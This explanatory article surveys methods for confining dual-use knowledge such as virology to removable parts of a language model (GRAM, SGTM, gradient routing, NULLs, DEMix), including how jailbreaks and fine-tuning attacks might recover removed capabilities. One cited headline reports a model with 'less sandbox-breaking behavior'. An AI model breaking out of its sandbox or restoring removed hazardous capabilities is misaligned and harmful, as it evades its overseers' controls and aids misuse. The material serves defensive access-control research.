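# Confining capabilities to parts of a neural network: routing during pre-training compared with adapters added afterwards

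## What does it mean to confine a capability to part of a network, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. In an ordinary model, nobody chooses which weights hold which ability. Knowledge of viruses, chess openings and French spelling is spread through the same weights, so a developer cannot remove one without disturbing the others. Confining a capability means training the network so that a chosen ability, such as knowledge of virology, sits mostly in a small set of weights reserved for it. The developer can then switch off or delete those weights, and the rest of the model still works.

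The usual reason for confining a capability to part of a network is access control. Virology is a dual-use subject because it helps people make vaccines but could also help them make weapons. A vetted biosecurity laboratory might therefore get a model with advanced virology knowledge, while everybody else gets the same model without it, equally good at everything else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), written at the company AE Studio with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares two ways of building such a model. The first controls which weights learn from which data during the main training run, and the second adds a small trainable part afterwards. Anthropic uses neither method commercially for this purpose. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company calls the results preliminary and says it is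 not sure it will ever apply the first method to its products.

In late 2026 developers mostly control access to capabilities from outside the model, by filtering requests and vetting users. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for which organisations must apply, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests in a risky field. When a classifier flags a biology request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, which happens with most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish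 Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI widened one such programme in May 2026 with *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which gives vetted developers and US government partners access to the model GPT-Rosalind.

Wybitul defends the general idea in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), arguing that the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, so a system that screens only the question will sometimes refuse honest people and help dangerous ones. Such questions are common in biology. For example, Anthropic noted in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. It also conceded that the public model was not yet usable for professional biology research, because virology, toxicology and molecular design all triggered the fallback.

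Vetting users can give honest biologists access, but it does less to stop attackers, because refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the weights for anyone who gets past them. If the public version lacked the virology weights, an attacker who used a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) could extract much less.

### Weights, layers and loss

Almost every current language model is a Transformer, a stack of blocks with the same design. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. Inside a block, an attention layer carries information between positions in the text, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the position's list by one matrix of weights to get a longer list of "hidden units", applies a simple non-linear function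 to each unit, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The main models in Roland and colleagues' comparison have about 800 million weights in 24 blocks, and each MLP layer expands 1,600 numbers into 6,400 hidden units.

An MLP layer's output is a sum with one term for each hidden unit. A developer can add or remove a few hundred units without changing the terms that the other units contribute for the same input. This makes the MLP layer a convenient place for an auxiliary module, a small set of weights that is dedicated to one subject and can be switched on or off. Ablation means switching off or deleting such a module. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this by setting the weights reserved for the subject to zero after training.

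During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the cross-entropy loss is the average over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 54 for the right token, and a loss of 4.10 to about 1 in 60. The gradient for each weight is how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A gradient update moves the weights a small step towards lower loss.

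A developer can apply the update to only some of the weights. Both approaches in this comparison depend on this, and Shilov and colleagues note that in both, the whole network takes part in the prediction but only a chosen part of it changes.

Pre-training is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The network starts with random weights and is trained on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, shorter training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it to adapt a model, but an attacker with access to the weights can also use it to restore a capability the developer removed.

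### Core data, auxiliary domains and profiles

Roland and colleagues sort their training text by subject into core data and four auxiliary domains. The general-purpose core data consists of 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages, 2.4 billion of computer code and 160 million of general scientific papers. It trains the core weights, which are always active and shared by every version of the model. Each auxiliary domain is a specialised body of data that teaches a capability the developer wants to confine. The four domains are virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stands in for a company's private code. Each contributes about 40 million tokens, a quarter of one per cent of the total.

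A capability profile is the set of capabilities that a given version of the model should have. If we number the datasets from 1 to $N$, with the core as 1, a profile $S$ is any selection of these numbers that includes 1. The auxiliary domains in $S$ form the retain set, and the other auxiliary domains form the forget set. For the laboratory in the example, the profile is core plus virology, so virology is in the retain set and the other three domains are in the forget set. Four auxiliary domains allow sixteen profiles, and most of the experiments use five: the core alone, and the core with each domain in turn.

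The word "capability" overstates what these experiments switch on and off. Roland and colleagues assign labels by dataset and describe no step that removes virology from the web pages, so an educational page about influenza counts as core data. Their virology module holds what the research papers add to that. A developer worried about weapons would have to label the data more carefully, but some dual-use knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly. Anthropic raises this difficulty for every approach discussed here.

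### Data filtering as the reference

The simplest way to make a model without virology knowledge is data filtering, which means leaving out the virology data and training from scratch on the rest. Data filtering is the reference for judging other removal methods because the model never learned the capability, so its weights contain no hidden virology knowledge for an attacker to recover.

There is good evidence that data filtering works. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These models did about as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine. In biology, the subject closest to medicine, they did slightly worse than the unfiltered model when the filter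 worked on single tokens.

Filtering has two drawbacks. The first is that it needs good labels, which are expensive at the scale of a pre-training corpus. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous biology, and filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. The second drawback, which matters more for access control, is that a filtered model has one fixed capability profile. A version for the laboratory and a version for the public need two complete pre-training runs, and sixteen profiles need sixteen, which no developer of a very large model would pay for.

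Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the profiles from a single pre-training run. The model trains on core and auxiliary data together, and the label on the data determines which weights it can update, a technique called gradient routing. After training, the developer picks a profile by choosing which modules to keep. An earlier, related method, selective gradient masking (SGTM) by Shilov and colleagues, reserved one removable set of weights for one unwanted subject.

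In the adapter approach, the developer pre-trains a model on core data only, freezes its weights, and then trains a separate LoRA adapter on each auxiliary domain. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the effect of the frozen ones. Roland and colleagues call their version FT-LoRA. With every adapter off, the model is a filtered model in the strict sense, because its core weights were never trained on the auxiliary data. The doubt about FT-LoRA is whether a small adapter added after pre-training can learn enough of its domain. For GRAM, it is how much of the domain the core weights learn despite the routing.

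### Four measures

A method can fail in more than one way, so Roland and colleagues score each version of a model on four measures. Core performance, measured on the core data, shows whether confinement has damaged the model in general. Retain performance is the average over the auxiliary domains the profile keeps. Forget performance is the average over the domains the profile excludes, where a lower score is better.

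Elicited forget performance tests whether a model has lost a capability or only appears to have lost it. Some ways of removing a capability after training suppress it without erasing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Roland and colleagues therefore fine-tune each model on a small sample of every excluded domain, keep the best loss, and score it again. In the 800-million-weight experiments, the sample is 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what the domain supplied in training. Fine-tuning can repeat this sample up to 200 times. This represents an attacker with modest resources. An attacker with far more virology text could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model by teaching it the subject.

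### The compute ratio

All four scores are measured as compute ratios, which express a loss as an amount of training. The baseline is an ordinary Transformer of the same size, trained on all the core and auxiliary data. For any other version of the model, the compute ratio is the fraction of the baseline's training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss on the same domain. A ratio of 0.5 means the model's loss matches the baseline's halfway through training, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the fully trained baseline's.

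To compute it, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times in the course of its training, at equal intervals. They then fit a curve that gives the loss after $s$ training steps:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $A$ sets the overall height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how steeply the loss falls, and $s_0$ shifts the curve sideways so that it fits the early steps. Each domain gets its own three numbers. Solving for $s$ gives the inverse, which turns a loss $\ell$ into the number of steps at which the baseline would have reached it:

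$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The last step is a division. The numerator is the step count for the variant's final loss, and the denominator is the step count for the baseline's own final loss:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{variant}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $A = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, and that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is $10 \times 10{,}000^{-0.1}$, or about 3.98. A variant without the virology module has a loss of 4.10 on virology text. The baseline reached that loss at step $(10/4.10)^{10}$, or about 7,450. Dividing by 10,000 gives a compute ratio of about 0.75, which means that removing the module set the model back on virology by about a quarter of the baseline's training run.

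The raw gap in this example is 0.12, and it looks negligible. Whether it is depends on how hard the last 0.12 was to gain. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later on, at a rate that differs between domains and between model sizes, so the same gap can stand for quite different amounts of training. With $s_0 = 0$ the ratio simplifies to $(\ell_{\text{baseline}}/\ell_{\text{variant}})^{1/\alpha}$, which makes the effect easy to check. The rows below all have a gap of 0.12:

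| Illustrative case | $\alpha$ | Baseline's final loss | Variant's loss | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 3.98 | 4.10 | 0.75 |
| A domain where loss falls faster | 0.2 | 3.98 | 4.10 | 0.86 |
| A larger model with a lower loss | 0.1 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 0.63 |

The three results have equal gaps, but in terms of training they range from losing a seventh of a run to losing more than a third. The drawback of this conversion is that it is sensitive to small changes in loss. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a loss just 1% above the baseline's lowers the ratio to about 0.91, so differences of a few hundredths between two methods may reflect very small differences in prediction.

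Two choices in the procedure affect how to read the results. The fitted curve has no floor, although real text has some unpredictability that training can't remove. Roland and colleagues leave the floor out so that every loss has a step count, including losses below the baseline's final one. A variant that beats the baseline then gets a ratio above 1. They also divide by the step count that the curve assigns to the baseline's final loss, rather than by the number of steps the baseline took. The two can differ because the learning rate (the size of each update) falls over the last tenth of a run, which usually lowers the loss below its earlier trend. The same happens to a finished variant, so most of the distortion cancels in the ratio.

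The error bars on these ratios come from three training runs per method with different random seeds, except at the two largest model sizes, which had one run each. They don't include uncertainty in the baseline, because all three baseline runs are combined into a single curve.

Scientific papers have their own layout, citation style and section headings, and a model that had never been trained on papers would predict virology papers badly for that reason alone. As a control, the core data includes general papers converted in the same way as the auxiliary ones. Any remaining gap should then come from the subject.

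### Why perfect filtering does not score zero

In theory, the ideal forget ratio is 0, which means the model is no better at the excluded domain than an untrained network. Data filtering leaves the ratio far above 0. In Roland and colleagues' smallest experiment, the models learned from short children's stories on 48 topics, four of which served as auxiliary domains. Models that had never trained on a given topic still had an average forget ratio of 0.78 on it.

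The reason is that predicting a specialised text takes mostly general knowledge. A virology paper consists largely of ordinary English, which a model learns very well from the core data. One sample story opens with a boy waking before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. The baseline continued with a spaceship and a small green alien. A model trained without any stories about aliens continued with a dancing broomstick and a little robot that jumped out when the boy rubbed it. This continuation has no alien, but it is fluent and fits the opening, and much of its wording would match any story in the collection. A forget ratio should therefore be compared with the ratio of a filtered model of the same size. If a method scores 0.77 where filtering scores 0.78, it has removed about as much as there was to remove.

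Filtering's forget ratio falls as models grow. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small baseline improves on virology text mainly by getting better at language in general, which a filtered model does equally well. A larger baseline would already have those general skills, so more of its further improvement would come from learning virology, which the filtered model can't match.

A large model with a low ratio can still be better at virology than a small model with a high one, because the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. The larger model in the table has a baseline that ends at a loss of 2.50. If removal brought its ratio down to 0.50, its loss on virology would be about 2.68. The small model in the first row has a ratio of 0.75 and a loss of 4.10, so the large one would still predict virology text far better. The two ratios also represent very different amounts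 of training. Roland and colleagues' models range from 50 million weights and about 1 billion core tokens to 5 billion weights and 99 billion core tokens. If compute grows with weights times tokens, half of the largest run equals roughly 5,000 complete runs of the smallest. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Roland and colleagues warn that the bigger models remain better, in absolute terms, at the capabilities they were supposed to lose. An attacker cares about the absolute level, so a falling ratio does not by itself show that the model has become safe to release.

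Ratios from different studies also can't be compared directly. Rathi and Radford use a closely related measure and get very different figures. They report that filtering single medical tokens out of the training text of a 1.8-billion-parameter model slows its progress on medicine 7,000-fold, and that filtering whole documents slows it about 30-fold. As fractions, those would be 0.00014 and 0.03. But they compare each filtered model with a series of unfiltered models of different sizes, rather than with a single run at one size. They also filter the web text itself, and they remove unrelated tokens from their medical test text, so the ordinary English that keeps Roland and colleagues' forget ratios high has little effect on their results.

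### Loss as a stand-in for ability

The measurements so far show how well a model predicts text, but the reason to restrict a capability is concern about what a person could do with the model's help. Roland and colleagues use loss because it generally predicts task performance well, and they acknowledge as a limitation that it may not give the whole picture.

Loss can overstate or understate how much of a capability has been removed. A network that has just lost a module may give far too low a probability to the excluded domain's words, which raises the loss even though a trivial correction would restore much of the performance. To avoid this problem when removing Spanish from a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues trained a simple correction to the output probabilities before they measured the loss. Elicited forget performance also offers some protection, since fine-tuning would quickly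 repair such a shallow fault. Loss can understate removal when a small average rise hides a large rise on the few words that carry the technical content.

The obvious remedy is to give the models tasks. Rathi and Radford used examination questions and open-ended questions about health, and the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on both, in agreement with the losses. These tests were informative only for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights. Smaller models scored too poorly, even when trained on all the medical text, to reveal any effect of filtering. Most of the models that Roland and colleagues compared, including the 800-million-weight models at the centre of their comparison, have fewer than 1.8 billion weights.

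## How can training decide which weights learn from which data?

In each training step, the network first predicts the tokens of a text (the forward pass). The training program then computes the gradient for every weight and updates the weights (the backward pass). A developer who wants virology papers to change only certain weights can intervene in either pass. One option is to leave the other weights out of the forward pass, so that they have no effect on the loss, their gradients are zero and they don't change. The other is to use the whole network for the prediction, then block the part of the gradient that would change those weights. Methods published since 2021 combine these two interventions differently, which affects how completely a capability can be removed and how much the rest of the model's performance declines.

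### DEMix: a separate expert for each domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) controlled which weights learned from each document by choosing which weights processed it in the forward pass. They adapted the mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer has several parallel versions, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to one or two of them. DEMix replaces the router with a label for each training document's origin, which sends all the document's tokens to the same expert. The corpus had eight domains, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments, so each MLP layer became eight experts, each as large as the original layer.

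DEMix gives each domain its own expert MLP, with no core MLP shared between them. When the network trains on a medical paper, the medical expert is the entire MLP layer, and the other seven experts are neither used nor updated. All domains share the attention layers and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers).

Gururangan and colleagues tested removal by switching off one expert at a time in a small model that used 125 million weights per token. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 18 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 18 for the right token. Average perplexity on a domain was 18.2 with all experts available and 28.5 without the domain's own expert. A model retrained without the domain scored 30.6, so switching off the expert raised perplexity by about five sixths as much as retraining did. They conjecture that most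 domain-specific learning happens inside the experts, but they offer no guarantee, because the attention layers and embeddings were trained on every document.

The lack of a shared core hurts performance on some domains. In the largest model, which used 1.3 billion weights per token, DEMix beat an ordinary Transformer on computer science papers and product reviews but did worse on web text, news and Reddit, and the two had equal averages. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the losses to overlap, since a domain that resembles the others benefits from weights trained on all of them. Each of their domains also had at least 700 million words. A virology expert built this way would have to learn everything an MLP layer does, including ordinary English, from the 40 million tokens of virology papers that Roland and colleagues used.

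Gururangan and colleagues also tried something close to the adapter approach. For each new domain, they copied the most similar existing expert and trained only the copy. The copy could already model English, so it only had to learn what was different about the new domain. Adding eight experts in this way lowered the largest model's average perplexity on eight new domains from 17.0 to 12.5, without worsening performance on the old ones.

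### Gradient routing: the whole network predicts, part of it learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, moved the intervention to the backward pass. Training software computes gradients by backpropagation, which treats the network as a graph of small calculations, or nodes. It starts at the loss and works backwards. For each node, it adds up the effects that the node's output has on the loss through all the later nodes that use it. Gradient routing multiplies each of these contributions by a factor that can differ from one training example to the next:

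$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $L(z_i)$ is the loss on example $z_i$, $v$ is a node, and $\text{child}(v)$ is the set of nodes that use its output directly. The tilde marks a derivative that routing may have altered. If every $\alpha$ is 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the connection for that example, so no gradient passes back through it, and values between 0 and 1 shrink the gradient. These factors don't change the forward pass.

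In practice this takes one line of code after a layer has computed its output, `act`:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

The function `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the training software treat them as constants. Suppose one entry of `act` is 3 and its mask is 0.25. The line computes 0.75 + 2.25 = 3, so the prediction does not change. The second term is treated as a constant, so only a quarter of the gradient passes through. With a mask of 0, the value is still 3 but no gradient passes.

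Cloud and colleagues first showed the effect on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Their autoencoder compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. During training, gradients from the digits 0 to 4 passed only through the first 16 numbers, and gradients from 5 to 9 only through the other 16. A penalty on large values encouraged the two halves to specialise. To test this, the researchers trained a second decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone, without letting it influence the encoding. This decoder reproduced 5 to 9 well but drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The separation does not arise by default, because digits share so many strokes that an ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of them can still encode the other five well.

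The other demonstration used a language model with 303 million weights. The residual stream of a transformer is a list of numbers for each token position that every block reads and adds to. Wherever the next token was "California", Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient for every entry of this list except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a constant to that first entry made the model write about California. "California" was also the vocabulary item most closely aligned with the entry in the network's output layer. Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento were near the top too, although the researchers had routed only "California". This tendency of related material to collect in the same place is called absorption, and it matters most when part of the data has no label.

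Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate to remove a capability. The developer first adds hidden units with random starting weights to some layers. The model then trains from scratch on all the data. On selected tokens from the unwanted subject, the developer reduces the learning rate of the original units in those layers. Sometimes the rate is negative, which pushes those units away from predicting such tokens. After training, the developer deletes the added units and briefly fine-tunes the model on the wanted data to repair the damage.

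Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those units raised the loss on hazardous biology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on ordinary educational web pages even more, by 1.94. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the loss on web pages was back within 0.03 of its starting value, which suggests that most of the general knowledge was still there and that the remaining units had come to rely on the deleted ones.

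In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to confine verbatim memorisation of repeated texts to one group of MLP units. They first used strict routing, in which repeated texts updated only that group and all other texts updated only the remaining units. Even with every unit in place, the model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the memorisation units also hurt its predictions on new text, and the harm grew as training went on. For a simplified linear network, they proved that units trained on separate data can still become dependent on each other, because they all contribute to the same forward pass. For example, if the memorisation units add a constant to every output, the other units learn to subtract it, and their answers are wrong once the memorisation units are removed.

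Gradient routing can also be combined with adapters added after pre-training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes routing into adapters on frozen, pre-trained models with up to 32 billion weights.

### Selective gradient masking

SGTM, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, differs from Expand, Route, Ablate in what the unreserved weights experience during training. Shilov and colleagues divide the data into three types, depending on how confident a classifier is about the subject:

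| Type of data | Weights active in the forward pass | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights, which are set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle row deals with the reliance problem. On text that certainly belongs to other subjects, the model trains without its reserved weights, so it has already learned to work without them when they are removed. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, also recommends occasionally training the reduced model during pre-training. This training need not be frequent. In Shilov and colleagues' main experiment, only 10% of the text on other subjects was labelled for this training, and the model trained normally on the remaining 90%.

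The top row differs from the earlier method in where it blocks the gradient. Cloud and colleagues blocked it at the activations, the values that units pass to each other, while SGTM blocks it at the weights. The difference is easiest to see in a single MLP layer. If we leave out the constant terms, the layer turns its input $x$ into hidden units $h$ and then into an output $y$:

$$h = \varphi(W_1 x), \qquad y = W_2 h$$

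Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. Backpropagation then computes, in this order,

$$\nabla W_2 = g_y h^{\top}, \qquad g_h = W_2^{\top} g_y, \qquad \nabla W_1 = \big(g_h \odot \varphi'(W_1x)\big)\,x^{\top}, \qquad g_x = W_1^{\top}\big(g_h \odot \varphi'(W_1x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $g_x$ is the signal that goes back to earlier layers.

Suppose the layer has 4,096 hidden units, 64 of them reserved for biology, and the text is about biology. Blocking activations means setting the other 4,032 entries of $g_h$ to zero. This protects the weights into those 4,032 units, because $\nabla W_1$ depends on $g_h$. But biology text still changes the outgoing weights of all 4,096 units, because $\nabla W_2$ depends only on $g_y$ and $h$, which the mask does not change.

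The disturbance comes from $g_x$, which after the mask contains only the part of the gradient that came through the 64 reserved units. Earlier layers still receive a gradient along the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP layer, but their updates are distorted because they leave out almost all of the effect that those layers' output has on the loss through this MLP layer.

SGTM completes backpropagation, then discards the gradients of all the unreserved weights, in both $W_1$ and $W_2$, before the update. This stops the unreserved outgoing weights from learning from the routed data, while the reserved weights in earlier layers still receive the correct gradients. Because the method disrupts training less, Shilov and colleagues can apply it in every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues let all the data update some layers.

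They tested these choices by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and 64 of 4,096 MLP hidden units for biology. With activation masking in the style of Cloud and colleagues, the finished model was only about as good as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training. Another version of SGTM let all data update the outgoing weights. It did slightly better on general topics than full SGTM but had a worse trade-off between keeping general knowledge and losing biology, as expected from the leak.

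SGTM slowed learning on general topics by 5 to 6%. Shilov and colleagues calculated this penalty much as Roland and colleagues calculate a compute ratio, but with a curve fitted to ordinary models of four sizes. A penalty of 5% corresponds to a ratio of 0.95. The penalty on biology was 99%, slightly higher than for a model trained on filtered data. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the penalty was 38% for SGTM, 7% for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 67% for a filter that also removed those three neighbouring subjects.

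The comparison with filtering is less favourable on general topics. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they saw more general text, and they finished 10% and 15% ahead of the ordinary model. The extra text does not fully explain the 10% gain, because dropping 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more of everything else. Either learning biology had used capacity that the small network needed for other subjects, or the conversion from loss to compute is off by a few points. If the conversion is off, the uncertainty in the 5% penalty is about as large as the penalty itself.

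For access control, the developer also needs the model to perform well with the reserved weights switched on. With the standard settings it didn't. Even before removal, the model had an 85% penalty on biology, so it would have been of little use to a vetted laboratory. This was probably because 64 hidden units and one attention head per layer had to learn nearly all the biology alone, while the rest of the network learned nothing from articles labelled as biology. Shilov and colleagues then reserved 256 units and let biology text update the embeddings and the outgoing MLP weights as well. The penalty on biology fell to 30% with the reserved weights on, and was still 88% with them off. Stricter blocking makes removal cleaner but leaves the model weaker in the reserved subject when those weights are on. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues developed from this line of work, has a setting that adjusts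 this balance.

### NULLs: no blocked gradients

A developer can reserve weights for one or a few subjects, but not for each of several million documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a method designed for that scale. It was motivated by the need to remove individual sources, for instance after a copyright claim, rather than to control access.

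NULLs divides the hidden units of each MLP layer into a shared backbone, which is always active, and a large pool of sink neurons. Each source has its own small selection of sinks, chosen by a pseudo-random number generator seeded with the source's name. The same name always gives the same sinks, so nobody needs to store a list. When the model trains on a document, the backbone and the source's sinks are active and learn in the normal way, while all the other sinks are off.

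In the Wikipedia experiment, each of about 6 million articles was a source. The model had 1 billion weights, and each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of them active for any one article. Each article has its own combination of sinks, but the individual sinks are shared. Each one serves one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles, and two articles have on average 1.25 sinks in common.

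Since nothing blocks the gradient, the backbone could in principle learn everything. Ghosal and colleagues explain why it mostly doesn't retain facts that appear in only one article. Each time the model trains on that article, both the backbone and the article's sinks learn some of the fact. In between, the backbone trains on millions of other articles, which partly undo the change. A sink trains on only one in 80 of those articles, so it keeps more of what it learned. After a few repetitions, the sinks predict the fact well enough that the loss is low and the backbone receives little gradient, so what the backbone learned of the fact fades. The backbone does retain facts that appear in many articles, because each of those articles reinforces them.

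To test this, Ghosal and colleagues turned facts from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions. They compared the model's probability for the right answer with its average probability for plausible wrong ones, and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. To "forget" an article, they activated the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. This left facts found in several articles almost unaffected. For most facts found only in the forgotten article, the ratio fell towards zero, and a model retrained without the article could also work out most of the ones that remained known. Two methods that try to erase an article after training damaged the shared facts about as fast as the specific ones.

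Ghosal and colleagues also tested a larger source, the seven Harry Potter novels. They sorted web text into 5,000 clusters by topic, treated the novels as one more cluster, and trained another model with 1 billion weights on all of it. With the novels' sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. Given the opening words of the first novel, the model continued with Hogwarts and Dudley when the sinks were on, and wrote about a city council meeting when they were off. With the sinks off, adversarial prompts and fine-tuning on parts of the books recovered no more of the novels than they did from the model trained without them. On four standard benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary Transformer.

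These results come from switching sinks off, which is weaker than deleting them. The weights are still in the file, and anyone with the file and the generator can rebuild an article's selection of sinks from its title. This does not matter while the developer runs the model on its own servers, but to release the weights safely, the developer would have to set the neurons to zero. Because articles share sinks, zeroing one article's neurons would also remove at least one of the 100 sinks from each of roughly 70% of the other articles, more than 4 million in total.

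Whether NULLs would suit virology depends on how the developer defines a source. If every paper were its own source, the common knowledge of the field would count as shared and be stored in the backbone, which access control has to prevent. The developer would have to decide before training to treat the whole field as one source, as with the novels. Ghosal and colleagues say that removing something that matches no predefined source is an open problem.

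In SGTM, a document labelled as biology cannot change the unreserved weights, because the training program discards those gradients. NULLs give a weaker assurance. A document's specific content tends to end up in its sinks because learning there meets less interference, but this tendency weakens when sources share more of their sinks. In the experiments, such overlap caused slight leakage into the backbone. The advantage of NULLs is that the backbone learns from every document, so general ability does not suffer.

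Each group has evidence against the other's approach, but from its own kind of task. Strict gradient masking did badly in Ghosal and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which had no equivalent of SGTM's training without the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tried a variant that they describe as closely resembling Memorization Sinks, the precursor of NULLs. It kept general knowledge better than SGTM but gave a worse trade-off on biology than simple filtering. Neither group tested the other's exact method, so neither result settles the matter. It is still plausible that the better approach depends on the task, because interference can push isolated facts out of shared weights, while training on a broad subject such as biology keeps reinforcing its basics.

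### Why an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is not enough

Many large language models are already mixture-of-experts models, but a developer can't count on finding separate virology experts to remove. A learned router selects experts separately for each token. Training adjusts the router to lower the loss and to use all experts about equally, and neither goal requires each expert to specialize in one subject.

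In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined two such models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They broke each model's internal state into recognisable features and, for every expert, picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. If an expert covered one subject, its 20 features would fall into a single cluster of related meanings. The features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with about 17 expected from random assignment. So experts have some thematic coherence, but each covers many unrelated topics.

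Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts may not specialize by subject. First, unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training pushes the router to use all experts equally. If a batch contains only a few subjects, the router can do this only by splitting each subject among experts.

Some measurements show stronger specialisation. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with 35 billion weights, the 64 busiest experts for computer code and the 64 busiest for Wikipedia text overlapped by 16%, when chance would give 25%. But this is an easy case, because code and prose differ in almost every token. The preference also falls well short of confinement, since the less busy half of the experts in each layer still handled 19% of the routing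 for code. Removing whole experts would be imprecise too, because *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that different subjects also rely on different neurons within the same expert.

Changing the training can produce more usable groups of experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) routed all the tokens in a document to experts from one limited pool, and balanced the load across many documents at once so that no single document had to use every expert. When they kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to each exam subject, average accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points for a standard model trained on the same data. With an eighth of the experts, the drops were 3 and 15 points.

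That is good evidence that a subject's experts can work without the others. Access control requires that the other experts can't do the subject's work, and a model could easily have the first property without the second. EMO also forms its groups without subject labels, so a developer can't decide beforehand that virology will have its own group. In GRAM and DEMix, the labels on the data determine which subjects get their own group.

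## How does one pre-training run produce several removable modules?

Roland and colleagues start with an ordinary Transformer whose weights are still random, and add a small MLP to every block for each auxiliary domain. Each of the 24 blocks in their 800-million-weight model then has five MLPs side by side: a large core MLP and small ones for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The 24 small virology MLPs together form the virology module. All the MLPs in a block read the same input $x$, and the block adds up their outputs:

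$$h_{\text{out}}(x) = E_1(x) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(x), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}$$

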